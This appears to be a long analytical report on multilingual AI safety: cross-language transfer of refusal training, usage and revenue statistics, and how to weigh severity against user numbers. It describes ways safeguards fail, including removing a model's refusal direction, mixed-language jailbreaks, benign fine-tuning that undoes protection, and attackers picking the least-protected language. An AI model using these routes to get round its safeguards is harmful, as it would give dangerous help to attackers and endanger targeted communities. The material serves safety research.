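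A lab can measure transfer by comparing the share of failures that safety training removes in each language. For example, a model might comply with 20% of harmful requests in both English and Amharic. If safety training in English lowers that rate to 2% in English and 5% in Amharic, it has removed 90% of the failures in English and 75% in Amharic, so most of the protection has carried over. If the Amharic rate fell only to 18%, the training would have removed 10% of the failures there, and the lab would need safety data in Amharic.

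### Why refusals carry over, and where they should not

As a language model reads a prompt, it turns the words into long lists of numbers called activations. Prompts that mean the same thing in two languages often produce similar activations, so a model that has learned to refuse a request in English may react to the Hindi version in the same way. Researchers can also look for refusal itself, by comparing the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts:

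refusal direction = average activation (harmful) − average activation (harmless)

If all languages share this direction, removing it should weaken refusals in all of them. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) tested a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B from which another developer had removed the direction. The modified model's failure rate averaged 68% across twelve European languages, compared with 3% for the original, and was about 50% or higher in every language.

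A refusal direction shared across languages does not guarantee that protection in one language carries over to others. A method called PolyRefuse pushes a model's activations towards refusal while it answers, without any training. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on four small models in ten languages. The average failure rate rose slightly in three of the models and fell slightly in the fourth. Perhaps the push has little effect when the model has not recognised that a request is harmful.

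Safety work in English is likely to transfer less well to languages the model understands poorly. It is also likely to miss harms that have no English counterpart, such as ethnic threats made in words that look harmless. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) argues that protection against such harms depends on how much the model knows about a culture.

Prompts that mix languages are another weak point. The woman in London who writes to a chatbot in Hindi might use English words in the same sentence, and Lemofouet and colleagues point out that many people in Africa normally speak this way. They cite 2025 research in which mixed-language prompts got past the safeguards of GPT-3.5 up to 67% of the time and those of GPT-4 up to 40%. Both models are now very old, so these rates are weak evidence about current ones.

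### What English training achieves alone

In 2024, Shen and colleagues found that safety training helped high-resource languages more than low-resource ones. According to Lemofouet and colleagues, Shen's team linked the failures in low-resource languages to the uneven mix of languages in the text from which models first learn. But other researchers found that year that training models in English to avoid toxic text also made their output less toxic in other languages. Both results could be right, since avoiding insults may take less understanding than recognising a dangerous request.

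In a more detailed test, Krasnodębska and colleagues created 2,889 training examples in each of twelve languages. Every example had a harmful prompt, a refusal and a harmful answer. They used the examples to train two Llama models whose refusal direction had been removed, so that they could see how much refusal behaviour each set restored. The training method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), makes the refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely. The table gives failure rates on 1,400 new harmful prompts per language.

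| Training languages | Examples | 8B model, six higher-resource languages | 8B model, six lower-resource languages | 70B model, six higher-resource languages | 70B model, six lower-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 2,889 | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| Six higher-resource | 17,334 | 2.6% | 3.9% | 0.6% | 5.2% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.9% |
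| All twelve | 34,668 | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

The researchers conclude that safety training in English alone is not enough, and the larger model's results support this. After English-only training, it still failed on 19.8% of prompts in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak. After training in all twelve languages, it failed on 1.5% and 0.7%. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the twelve-language training used twelve times as many examples. But training in the six higher-resource languages, with six times as many examples as English alone, only reduced the average failure rate in the other six from 9.1% to 5.2%. Adding those six languages, which doubled the data, reduced it to 0.8%. The choice of languages therefore seems to have mattered as well as the amount of data.

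The smaller model gave nearly the opposite result. Its average failure rate was lower after English-only training (2.5%) than after training in all twelve languages (3.5%). The researchers also trained it on one language at a time, with 2,889 examples each. In seven of the eleven languages other than English, the English examples protected better than the same number of examples in that language. The failure rate in Latvian, for instance, was 6.2% after English training and 8.1% after Latvian training.

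Transfer was much weaker in the other direction. Training in Latvian reduced the failure rate in English from 75% to 35%, while training in English almost eliminated it. Krasnodębska and colleagues report that protection carried over well between related languages such as Polish and Czech, or Spanish and Portuguese, but training in English protected each of these four languages better than training in its relative did.

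A lab should be careful about concluding from this that it can skip safety training in Slovak. After English-only training, the smaller model answered in the user's language nearly 40% less often in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. Some of its refusals may therefore have been in English, which not every Slovak reader would understand. Both models had also gone through Meta's safety training before they lost their refusals, so the English examples may have restored earlier behaviour in Slovak rather than taught the models something new.

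The preferred answer in every training example was a refusal, which could teach a model to refuse too much. General knowledge scores barely changed, but the main results include no over-refusal rate. Neuwinger and colleagues later tested a Llama 3.1 8B model trained on these examples and found that it failed on almost none of the harmful MultiJail prompts in any of ten languages, but a model that refused everything would have done equally well.

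### Using the model's own English as the teacher

Writing good answers in every language is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to reuse what a model already does well in English. Zhao and colleagues' 2025 method, multilingual reward-gap optimisation (MPO), uses the reward gap, which is how much higher the model scores a safe answer than an unsafe one. If the gap were 5 in English and 1 in Swahili, MPO would train the model to bring the Swahili gap closer to 5.

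Accounts differ on how much data MPO needs. Lemofouet and colleagues describe it as a way to avoid collecting pairs of good and bad answers in each target language. But to compare MPO with their own method, Qin and colleagues had GPT-4o write a safe and an unsafe answer to every training prompt in the prompt's language. They put the cost of such data at $1,200.

The gains are uncertain too. In Qin and colleagues' tests on MultiJail, MPO reduced the average failure rate of Llama 3 8B from 21.2% to 11.8%. Neuwinger and colleagues tested a public MPO version of Llama 3.1 8B on the same prompts and found no improvement. The MPO version failed on 3.9% of the non-English prompts, compared with 3.3% for the ordinary version. The two teams used different judges, but each team used the same judge for the model with and without MPO. Both tests used only harmful prompts, so they could not detect over-refusal.

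Qin and colleagues' own method, multilingual self-distillation, needs translated prompts but no answers. It runs two copies of the same model. The "student" sees a harmful prompt in, say, Bengali. The "teacher" sees the Bengali prompt, the English version and an instruction to reason in English before answering in Bengali. Training then makes the student's choice of each next word more like the teacher's:

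loss = average over words of [weight × difference between student's and teacher's probabilities]

weight = teacher's certainty × (1 − student's probability for the teacher's preferred word)

If the teacher's certainty is 0.9 and the student gives the teacher's preferred word a probability of 10%, the weight is 0.81. If the student gives it 90%, the weight is 0.09. Training therefore concentrates on words where the teacher is confident and the student is likely to choose a different word, such as the first words of a refusal. (The method uses tokens rather than words, and it rescales the weights within each answer.)

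The researchers trained on prompts in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, drawn from a set of 2,800 questions that professionals had translated and proofread. They tested ten languages, six of which were not in the training data. Llama 3 8B's average failure rate on MultiJail fell from 21.2% to 2.0%. It fell from 69.5% to 4.1% in Swahili and from 39.4% to 5.1% in Javanese, neither of which was in the training data. This is strong evidence of transfer, at least for a model that can already write the language.

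Alibaba's Qwen3 8B could not write Swahili well. After safety training, its failure rate in Swahili fell only from 94.9% to 67.6%, but Qin and colleagues count garbled answers as failures, and only 6.7% of the trained model's answers were unsafe. In one example, the model reasoned correctly in English that the request was harmful, then produced nonsense in Swahili. The safety training had carried over to the model's judgement, but a Swahili speaker would still have received no usable answer.

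The method also depends on the model already being safe in English, since the student can only copy what the teacher does. When the researchers gave the teacher ready-made refusals instead of the English prompt and the instruction to reason, Llama 3's score on a multilingual knowledge test fell from 48% to 19%. With the English prompt and reasoning, the score stayed at 48%. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that a teacher could over-refuse, and a student would probably learn to do the same.

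The researchers estimate that their method requires no spending on answers, compared with $650 for ordinary training on safe answers in each language. Neither figure includes the cost of checking the translated prompts.

### From 2,000 English prompts to 44 languages

Neuwinger and colleagues automated nearly all of this work in October 2026. Their pipeline takes an English prompt and replaces the words that make it harmful with labelled gaps. A model translates this template, then fills the gaps in the target language. In an invented example, the gap in "Write a post recruiting people to [extremist group]" could be filled with a made-up group, a real local one or, to make the request harmless, a football club. A second model checks the results.

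The researchers expanded 2,000 English prompts into 44 languages, including Amharic, for training, and a separate set of 200 prompts into 60 languages for testing. In total, the pipeline produced about two million validated prompts. People checked very few of them. Safety experts made 600 judgements, in 15 sets of ratings covering 11 languages. They rated the prompts 4.4 out of 5 for naturalness and agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels, but only 65% of the "harmless" ones.

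The team trained several small open models on refusals and helpful answers to these prompts, mixed with general instruction data, and then applied direct preference optimization (DPO). The table shows the results for Apertus (a Swiss model), Olmo (from the Allen Institute for AI) and Llama, with failure rates measured on translated harmful prompts.

| | Apertus 8B | Olmo 3 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
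| Failures, 43 trained languages besides English | 10.2% → 1.1% | 24.3% → 2.8% | 16.0% → 2.0% |
| Failures, 16 languages not in training | 11.0% → 2.3% | 15.1% → 3.3% | 16.0% → 2.1% |
| Over-refusal in English | 20.8% → 6.2% | 10.3% → 10.1% | 6.4% → 5.8% |
| Over-refusal, average of other languages | 10.3% → 6.3% | 2.7% → 19.8% | 4.5% → 5.3% |

Safety improved almost as much in languages missing from the training data as in those included, but many of the missing languages have close relatives in the data. Bosnian speakers probably benefited from the Croatian and Serbian examples, and Galician speakers from the Portuguese and Spanish ones. Zulu and Hausa had less help of this kind, and Apertus improved much less in them. Its failure rate fell from 12.4% to 9.7% in Zulu and from 11.1% to 6.9% in Hausa. Llama's fell further in Zulu, from 26.9% to 6.4%.

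The result for a single language can be unpredictable. After the same training, Apertus's failure rate in Amharic fell from 31.8% to 1.3% and Llama's from 15.3% to 3.6%, but Olmo's rose from 5.8% to 23.1%. Before the training, Olmo's Amharic may have been too poor for it to give harmful help. A lab that looked only at Olmo's average over 43 languages would have thought the model had become much safer for everyone.

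Olmo also became less useful outside English. Its over-refusal rate barely changed in English but rose about sevenfold in other languages, and in Swahili it went from 0.3% to 45.1%. Some of these refusals may have been right, since the experts thought that many of the supposedly harmless prompts were not harmless. Still, Safety Cost is meant to capture this kind of loss. All three models also became worse at mathematics. Llama's score on a set of school word problems fell from 84% to 69%. The researchers think the quality of the general instruction data they used may partly explain this drop.

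Local versions of the prompts expose weaknesses that translation alone misses. Before training, the models failed about equally often on prompts with local names and prompts with generic ones, but the two sets of failures overlapped by less than half. After training, Apertus failed on 0.1% of the local prompts and Llama on about 1%, even in languages that were not in the training data.

The models may still be unsafe against some local harms, because each local prompt began as an English one and a model wrote the lists of local groups and events. The pipeline can put an Ethiopian militia into an American question about extremism, but it is unlikely to produce a prompt about a kind of fraud that exists only in Addis Ababa.

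### What the first few hundred examples buy

The best way to measure diminishing returns would be to train the same model on 100, 500 and 2,000 safety examples in one language and compare the results. None of these studies did this, so nobody can say with much confidence when a lab should stop adding Amharic data and move on to another language.

The closest evidence comes from a test in which Qin and colleagues limited training to 30 minutes on one processor. In that time, self-distillation reduced Llama 3's failure rate from 21.2% to 2.7%, about 97% of the improvement it made in the main experiment. For Qwen3, the figure was 92%. One pass through Llama's training data took 2.1 hours, so half an hour probably covered about a quarter of it, or roughly 700 prompts in each of the four languages.

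If Amharic behaved similarly, the team with 300 hours could get most of the benefit in a small part of that time. At a minute each, an Amharic speaker could check 700 translated prompts in less than 12 hours. But the prompts in four languages probably reinforced one another, so 700 in Amharic alone might achieve less. The rapid gain may also be specific to a method that draws out abilities the model already has in English.

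Beyond a certain point, better data seems to help more than extra data. Lemofouet and colleagues describe work on Hindi in which 40,000 carefully filtered training examples matched or beat 200,000 unfiltered ones. That work was on alignment in general, which includes safety but covers all training that teaches a model to give the kinds of answers people prefer. Neuwinger and colleagues produced up to 15 harmful versions of each English prompt in each language and found that further versions added little variety or quality.

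*Budget-Xfer* (Idris, Eiselen and Mitra, 2026) studied how to divide a fixed number of labelled training sentences among languages, which is close to the problem that labs face. The models trained only on other languages, then had to find names in text, or judge whether a message was positive, negative or neutral, in Hausa, Yoruba and Swahili. The study did not test safety. It compared four ways of choosing the training sentences, in 288 training runs. One took every sentence from the language most similar to the target. The other three spread the sentences over five languages, chosen by similarity, by a mix of similarity and variety, or at random.

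Spreading the budget worked better. On a scale from 0 to 1, models that learned from five languages scored 0.57 on average, and those that learned from one scored 0.47. This was mainly because the single language often had too little data to fill the budget. For Hausa sentiment, the most similar language was Swahili, which had only 1,810 labelled sentences for a budget of 5,000 or 10,000. On average, the single-language runs could use only 57% of their budget. In the one case where the best language had enough data, using it alone gave the highest score.

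*Budget-Xfer* is therefore weak evidence that variety is valuable in itself. It mostly shows that a lab should not allot 5,000 examples to a language in which it can find only 1,800. The method used to choose the five languages made no clear difference, and larger budgets added almost nothing. Going from 10,000 to 15,000 sentences changed the average score for finding names by −0.008, and going from 5,000 to 10,000 changed the score for sentiment by +0.012. All of these budgets are far beyond the first few hundred examples, and none of the sentences were in the language being tested, so the experiment can't show how much a first small batch of Amharic would help.

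### Harmless training can undo the protection

Companies and outside developers often fine-tune a finished model, training it further for a particular job such as customer service in Portuguese. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects safety when the new data is harmless. They wrote 1,000 ordinary questions and answers with a model's help, checked that none touched on safety, and translated them into eight languages. They fine-tuned six small models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families on one language at a time. Repeated runs and variations produced 357 models, which they tested on 440 harmful prompts, in English and in the language of the fine-tuning.

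Fine-tuning Gemma 3 4B in English hardly changed its behaviour in English. After fine-tuning in Portuguese, it complied with four times as many harmful prompts in Portuguese as before. Yet fine-tuning in languages other than English generally made it more cautious in English, so a developer who repeated only the English safety test would probably have concluded that the model was still safe.

Fine-tuning in one language could also weaken protection in another. The smaller Gemma 3 1B originally complied with 30% of the harmful prompts in English. That rose to 66% after fine-tuning in English and 77% after fine-tuning in Hindi. The researchers had deliberately used strong training settings, but with gentler ones compliance still rose to 44% after English and 45% after Hindi.

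Fine-tuning did not make every model less safe. After fine-tuning in Hindi, the smallest model, Qwen3 0.6B, complied with 37% of harmful English prompts, down from 83%. It also followed harmless instructions less often, so it may simply have become worse at answering. Neither a model's score on a general knowledge test nor the size of the change inside it reliably predicted whether it would become less safe. In five of the six models, fine-tuning in English caused the largest shift in the internal direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts, but it often changed compliance with harmful requests the least.

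These models are tiny compared with Claude or GPT, and the 3B and 4B models changed less than the smallest ones, so the results may not apply to the largest systems. They matter most for open models that other people adapt. A firm in Addis Ababa that fine-tunes a small model on harmless Amharic conversations could remove protection that the original developer had paid for, without either company noticing. (The nine languages included no African one, so the size of this risk in Amharic is unknown.)

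Hawkins and colleagues recommend that developers test fine-tuned models in several languages. Protecting speakers of each language therefore takes repeated work, because a lab that has measured its model's failure rate in Amharic has to measure it again after further training. Even if the lab reuses its 1,500 prompts, grading the new answers by hand would take about 50 hours each time.

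## Weighing the number of users against the severity of harm

A manager who approves 50 hours of Amharic grading after every update will eventually have to explain why those hours didn't go to Spanish. The simplest argument for Spanish is that more people use the model in Spanish. Suppose a model gives dangerous medical advice in one of every 100,000 conversations, whatever the language. With 50 million conversations a week in Spanish and 50,000 in Amharic (both invented figures), it gives 500 dangerous answers a week in Spanish and one every two weeks in Amharic. Halving the failure rate would prevent 250 dangerous answers a week in Spanish and about one a month in Amharic.

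Widely used languages also tend to bring in the money that pays for testers. A lab that lost its largest markets over a safety scandal would have less to spend on testing in every language, including those with few users.

Testers can also use real conversations to find what they have overlooked. Anthropic (2026) samples conversations with Claude every day for its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use the model. In the June edition, personal conversations made up around 35% of the total on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends, when people asked for less help with slide decks and more with emotional support, medical questions and investment advice. A team that had tested mostly work requests could see from these figures how much it was missing. But the method works best where traffic is heavy. Tax questions were eight times as common on April 14, the day before the US filing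 deadline, as on an average day in May. A similar rise in questions from Ethiopia would probably be too small to notice in worldwide figures.

### Users, messages and revenue

More than half of ChatGPT's active users write mostly in a language other than English, most commonly Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports more than 1 billion users in total, so this group includes over 500 million people. If OpenAI divided its safety work by number of users, more than half of it would be in languages other than English. The number of users cannot explain why the industry's public tests of weapons and hacking risks are still mostly in English.

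Google's Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in August 2026, according to *More than 1 billion people are using the Gemini app every month* (Google, 2026). *How Gemini is speaking the language of Southeast Asia* (Chadha and Saini, 2026) reports that people in six Southeast Asian countries write nearly 70% of their prompts in native languages. The share is 89% in Vietnam, 87% in Thailand and 84% in Indonesia.

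Anthropic reported in January 2026 that the United States, India, Japan, the United Kingdom and South Korea led in overall use of claude.ai. Anthropic's main test of harmful requests includes Korean but not Japanese, so the company can't have chosen the test's languages by usage alone.

Message counts measure exposure better than user counts, because someone who sends a hundred messages has more chances of getting a bad answer than someone who sends one. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) ranks countries by messages per person, leaving out business accounts and Codex, the company's coding tool. The order changes with the measure used, as in another OpenAI report where the United States and India rank first by total users but Singapore and the Netherlands are among the leaders by share of population.

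None of these rankings shows how many messages people send in Amharic. When OpenAI tracks the growth of languages, it assigns each user only the language they write in most. A person who sends six messages in English and four in Amharic counts only as an English user. The company also leaves under-18s out of its adoption figures, so a lab that relied on those figures alone would give no weight to the fifteen-year-old in Lagos.

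A country's share of users can be much larger than its share of revenue. TechRepublic's *India Hits 100M Weekly ChatGPT Users, Becoming OpenAI's Second-Largest Market* reports that India had 100 million of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users. Rediff's *India Saw 16% Of Global GenAI App Downloads In 2025* (2026) cites Sensor Tower figures showing that India had 16% of the world's downloads of generative AI apps in 2025 but less than 1% of the money people spent in them. An average download elsewhere therefore brought in about 19 times as much as one in India, or more, partly because companies were offering their apps free there.

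The United States had 10.3% of the ChatGPT app's lifetime installs but nearly 40% of its revenue, according to 9to5Mac's *Appfigures* (2025), so each American install brought in more than five times as much as the average install elsewhere. India had 13.7% of installs. A lab that divided its safety work by number of users would give India a large share, while one that divided it by app revenue would give India almost nothing.

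Advertising may change these weights, though perhaps not by much. Only about 5% of ChatGPT's users pay, and almost 90% of them live outside the United States and Canada, according to The Decoder's *Only 5 percent of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users pay*. Pinterest, which the article uses as a comparison, earns $7.64 per user in the United States and 21 cents elsewhere. OpenAI now sells ChatGPT advertisements in more than 40 countries, and advertisers outside the United States bring in a growing share of the revenue.

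Customers may also pay for a model in one country while people use it in another. Anthropic earned less than 20% of its 2025 revenue from subscriptions and about a third from outside the United States, according to a Chinese report on its stock-market filing, Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示* (2026). Much of the non-subscription revenue probably came from businesses that build Claude into their own products. An American firm could therefore be paying for a customer-service chatbot that answers questions in Amharic.

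### Whether neglect feeds itself

Allocating safety testing by usage could perpetuate a chatbot's poor performance in a language. If the chatbot answers badly in Amharic, fewer people will write to it in Amharic. The company then sees little Amharic traffic, so it does little testing in Amharic and has little reason to improve the answers.

Some evidence suggests that people use AI less when it works poorly in their language. The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* points out that English accounts for nearly half of the world's web addresses, while some languages with hundreds of millions of speakers have few. It argues that models are often not accurate enough to be useful where knowledge is hardest to get. This is plausible, but the article doesn't compare quality with use. Chadha and Saini credit Gemini's growth in Southeast Asia, where active users more than doubled in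 a year, partly to its strength in local languages. If they are right, better service can also attract more users. But both work for Google, and they give no figures for a region where Gemini handled local languages less well.

Low use may also be due to income. In its January report, Anthropic found that GDP per capita explains the uneven use of Claude among countries well. People in poorer countries have less money for subscriptions and devices, and their languages also tend to have less data, so it is hard to tell how many of them stay away because the answers are bad.

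In March, Anthropic (2026) reported that the 20 countries with the highest use of Claude per person accounted for 48% of population-adjusted use, up from 45%. Countries with low adoption had fallen slightly further behind. OpenAI, by contrast, found that ChatGPT's relative growth was fastest in Africa and Asia and in less developed countries. Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese had the largest percentage increases in their share of users since July 2023.

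That is hard to reconcile with a loop that traps every neglected language, but it doesn't rule the loop out. Fast percentage growth is easier from a low base. OpenAI also compared only languages with at least 1 million active users in June 2026, so a language whose speakers had tried ChatGPT and given up could not appear in the list.

Anthropic's March report describes another way an early lead could grow. After Anthropic adjusted for task, model and country, people who had joined at least six months earlier had a conversation success rate about four percentage points higher than that of newer users. Anthropic thinks users may learn by practice, in which case the benefits of early adoption "may be self-reinforcing". This would widen the gap between countries even if the company tested every language equally well. But Anthropic cannot see the people who left, so part of the difference may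 come from dissatisfied users giving up.

Testing is tied more closely to usage at OpenAI, which draws its hardest evaluations from user traffic, than at Anthropic, which tests the same seven languages regardless of how many people use each. Safety training that carries over from other languages may also protect speakers of a language that gets little attention.

Each part of the loop is plausible, but little evidence supports the loop as a whole. The labs could test its first step with data they already have. If a new model were much better in Hausa but no better in Yoruba, and Hausa use then grew faster than Yoruba use, the improved quality would be a likely cause. Most speakers of both languages live in Nigeria and its neighbours, so other explanations would be less likely.

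Even without a feedback loop, low traffic in a language is weak evidence of low need. An Amharic speaker who gets poor answers may switch to English, and the company will then count her as an English user. She may then describe a medical problem in a language she knows less well.

### What makes a harm severe

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, offer an alternative to following usage. They are not legally binding, but companies often cite them, as Facebook's human rights director did to defend its country tiers. Under the principles, the severity of a harm depends on three things:

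- **Scale:** how grave the harm is
- **Scope:** how many people it affects
- **Irremediability:** how far it is impossible to restore those people to the position they were in before

A company that cannot deal with every harm at once should start with the most severe ones and those that would become irreversible if it waited.

The severity of a failure depends partly on how many people it harms, and market size doesn't measure this because it counts only customers. If a chatbot helps someone write threats against a village, the villagers count even if none of them has ever used it.

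Suppose 20,000 people use a model in a small language spoken in a war zone, and its bad advice about a wound or a dangerous road leads to two deaths a year on average. Another language has 50 million users, and each year one in a hundred of them loses an afternoon to a wrong answer about a form or a needless refusal. At four hours each, those 500,000 afternoons add up to 2 million hours, or about 228 years, more than two human lifetimes.

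A company that simply added up lost time could therefore favour the larger language. The Guiding Principles favour the smaller one, because the deaths are much graver than lost time and nobody can undo them. People disagree about whether enough small losses can ever outweigh a death, and better data would not settle that.

The example is artificial because it leaves out the grave harms that users of the larger language also suffer. If one in a million of them gets an answer that contributes to a suicide each year, that is 50 deaths a year. Putting the gravest harms first would then mean working on suicide in the larger language as well as on the war in the smaller one. Since severity is a way to rank harms rather than languages, a lab that took the principles seriously would look for grave failures in every language before it worked on minor ones in English.

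The principles set an order of priority but don't specify how many hours a company should spend on the gravest harm before it moves on to the next, or what to do if those hours would achieve little. Facebook's experience in Ethiopia showed that a high ranking does little for people if the company has no tools in their language.

*Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI* (2025) turns the principles into a method for testing models. A team first chooses a task that could threaten people's rights in a particular setting. It then measures the scope, scale and likelihood of the harm, and uses the results to judge the risk to each right. The paper's measures add likelihood, which any test of a future harm needs, but leave out irremediability. In the paper's example, the use of language models in political journalism, a team would have to consider separately whether a newspaper's correction could repair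 the damage.

### Who estimates severity, and how they get it wrong

At AI companies, the people who estimate severity are mostly policy staff and the specialists they consult. They may have little evidence for comparing countries. Popken and Raman (2026), in *Building LLMs?*, write that companies usually assess human rights risks, if at all, when they build a model into a product. None of the companies they interviewed said it had evaluated harms in many countries at once. A company that has studied the United States and India, but not Ethiopia, has no good basis for saying which of the three has the most severe harms.

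A lack of reports can make a dangerous place look safe. Facebook's fact-checking tool had this weakness while it collected only English posts from Ethiopia, and a lab whose staff don't read Amharic could similarly miss Amharic complaints about its chatbot.

Someone far away may also misjudge what an answer would do. The Frontier Model Forum points out that the same answer can be low-risk in one country and dangerous in another, depending on local laws, institutions and infrastructure. A grader in California who scores only the words will miss this difference. The grader's information may also be out of date. A war can start in a week, and Facebook reviewed long-term conditions in each country every six months.

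Estimates of rare harms are very imprecise. If a company estimates two deaths a year in the invented war zone, the true number could be one every five years or twenty a year, and the company would have trouble telling which. It also has an incentive to choose the low figure if the high one would oblige it to hire people. Staff responsible for a region have the opposite incentive, since a high estimate may get them a larger budget.

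Overestimating severity can hurt people too. Facebook's moderators mistook harmless Arabic posts for terrorist content. Similarly, a lab that treated every conversation about a war as grave could train its model to refuse a nurse's question about blast injuries. Several people who know the country could score the severity of each harm independently, then compare their answers. The spread would at least show how uncertain the scores are, though it would not make them correct.

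### When a chatbot stands in for a lawyer or teacher

How much harm a mistake does also depends on who is there to catch it. Popken and Raman, working at the University of California, Berkeley, interviewed 56 experts and professionals in 24 countries about how they use language models in law, education and journalism. With some exceptions, people in the Global South used them for more ambitious tasks than people in Europe, North America and Oceania, who tended to be more cautious. Where institutions were already short of staff, people had begun to use models in place of lawyers, teachers and journalists.

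Singapore's small claims tribunals, for example, use language models to give people legal information about filing their documents. No lawyers take part in these cases. Popken and Raman warn that a wrong answer could weaken a person's claim and their access to justice. Legal professionals in Singapore and Qatar also use models to translate interviews and documents, but they can check the translations before relying on them.

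Suppose a model makes a serious legal mistake in 4% of its answers. If a lawyer catches 90% of these mistakes, 0.4% of the answers do damage. If a person without a lawyer catches 10%, 3.6% do damage, nine times as many. As this invented example illustrates, two groups with the same failure rate in a safety evaluation can face very different risks.

Teachers can also affect how much harm a wrong answer does. One teacher in Mexico had students ask ChatGPT maths and physics questions and check its answers, so they could learn from its mistakes. Other educators there said they had received no guidance on using language models, and some schools have only one computer. A student who copies a wrong answer without checking it may learn it as fact. In the United Arab Emirates, an AI tutor translates lessons between English and Arabic and teaches thousands of students, so a repeated error could reach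 many of them before anyone noticed.

Where professionals are scarce, the stakes are higher, which is a reason to test models for both harmful mistakes and over-refusal. A needless refusal does little harm to someone who can call a lawyer, but it may leave a person in a small claims case with no help at all. People in South America, Africa, Asia and the Middle East were also generally positive about the effect of these tools on their communities. A lab should therefore not conclude that models ought to be more cautious wherever professionals are scarce.

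Interviews can show how people use a model and how a failure could hurt them, including uses a tester in California would never have guessed, but they can't show how often such harm occurs. The 56 interviews could not cover all 72 combinations of three professions and 24 countries. The interviewees were experts and professionals, so they may not have known what happened to a client or student after a bad answer. Popken and Raman mostly describe harms that could occur in courts and classrooms, rather than cases they counted.

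"Global South" is also only a rough guide to scarcity. The term includes rich countries such as Singapore, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, and Singapore's tribunals exclude lawyers by design. A lab choosing what to test would benefit more from knowing whether anyone checks the model's answer than from knowing whether the user lives in the Global South.

### Harm to users and deliberate misuse

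In all of these cases, the harm falls on the people who use the model or depend on someone who does. Such harms add up:

harm to users = sum over languages of (conversations × chance of a harmful failure × severity)

More conversations in a language mean more harm if nothing else changes, so the number of users matters even to a lab that cares mainly about severity.

Deliberate misuse can work differently, because an attacker can choose the least protected language. A simple way to describe the risk is:

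misuse risk = highest value in any language of (chance that the model complies × usefulness of its answer)

The table shows how this works with invented figures. Usefulness is relative to an answer in English.

| Language of the request | Chance that the model complies | Usefulness of the answer | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1% | 100% | 1.0% |
| Hindi | 3% | 90% | 2.7% |
| Amharic | 20% | 40% | 8.0% |
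| A language with almost no data | 60% | 5% | 3.0% |

An attacker would do best in Amharic. Halving the compliance rate in English would not reduce the risk, although it might be the best way to protect most ordinary users. Cutting the Amharic rate from 20% to 2% would lower its product to 0.8%, but the attacker could then switch to the language with almost no data, so the overall risk would fall only to 3%. This calculation does not include the number of speakers, which supports the Frontier Model Forum's exception for adversarial testing.

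The model complies most often in one of the table's languages, but its answers there are nearly useless, so that language is not the most dangerous. A lab that measured only refusals, and not uplift, would assign its testers to the wrong language. English answers may not always be the most useful, however, because some technical knowledge is available mainly in other languages. The Frontier Model Forum warns that English-only tests may understate what a model can provide.

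A filter that worked equally well in every language would weaken the case for concentrating on Amharic. If it stopped 90% of harmful answers in each language, the Amharic product, the highest in the table, would fall from 8% to 0.8% without any separate work on Amharic. With a filter that stopped 99% in English but only half in Amharic, the Amharic product would still be 4%.

It is unclear how close real filters come to this. The Frontier Model Forum says nobody yet knows whether weaker safety outside English comes from the models, the filters around them or both. In the Singapore-led joint exercise, resistance to jailbreaks was consistently the weakest of the five areas tested, especially outside English. That exercise tested two open models, so it offers little evidence about a commercial product with several filters.

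A persistent attacker may not need a weak language. If a model complies with 1% of harmful requests in English and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of at least one success. Attempts are rarely independent, since a model that refuses a request once will often refuse it again. Still, closing an account after repeated attempts may sometimes do more good than lowering the compliance rate in one more language. The attacker may also have other models to choose from, such as the Llama 3.1 70B with its refusals removed, so better safeguards for Claude in Amharic matter most where Claude can give help that such a model cannot.

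Misuse can also target a particular community. Someone who wants to incite violence among Amharic speakers has to write in Amharic, however strong the model's safeguards are in that language. The number of people the message could reach and the severity of the harm that might follow then both matter. To test for incitement in Amharic, the team needs Amharic speakers who would recognise it.

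## Children, people in crisis and minority groups

A lab can't divide testing hours among kinds of people as it does among languages, by finding each group's traffic and testing a sample. Software that easily recognises Amharic has much more trouble telling that the writer is fifteen, has an eating disorder or is thinking about suicide. People's circumstances also change faster than their language does, and someone in crisis one night can be asking routine questions a few days later.

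The same answer can also help one person and hurt another. A runner who asks how many calories she burns in a day needs a number, but someone with an eating disorder may treat that number as a limit to stay under. Anthropic found that when users described restricting their food, Claude Fable 5.1 still tended to calculate calorie figures, mostly to persuade them to eat more. On claude.ai, the company gives the model standing instructions to avoid precise nutrition figures when a conversation shows signs of disordered eating.

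Those instructions depend on what the user writes, not on a record of who the user is. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes a similar approach, in which software sends the parts of a conversation that show acute distress to models better suited to handle them. This protects people who have never told the company anything about themselves, but it misses those who hide their distress. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI acknowledged that its classifiers sometimes underestimated the severity of a message. It was also still working out how to respond when someone expresses suicidal intent in one chat and then opens another.

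### A small share of 800 million people

The percentages below are OpenAI's October 2025 estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of a mental-health crisis in a given week. They come from *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which does not give a total number of users. TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025) puts the total at more than 800 million a week. The numbers of people below are calculated from 800 million, so they are slight underestimates.

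| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | People, out of 800 million | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% (includes implicit signs) |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
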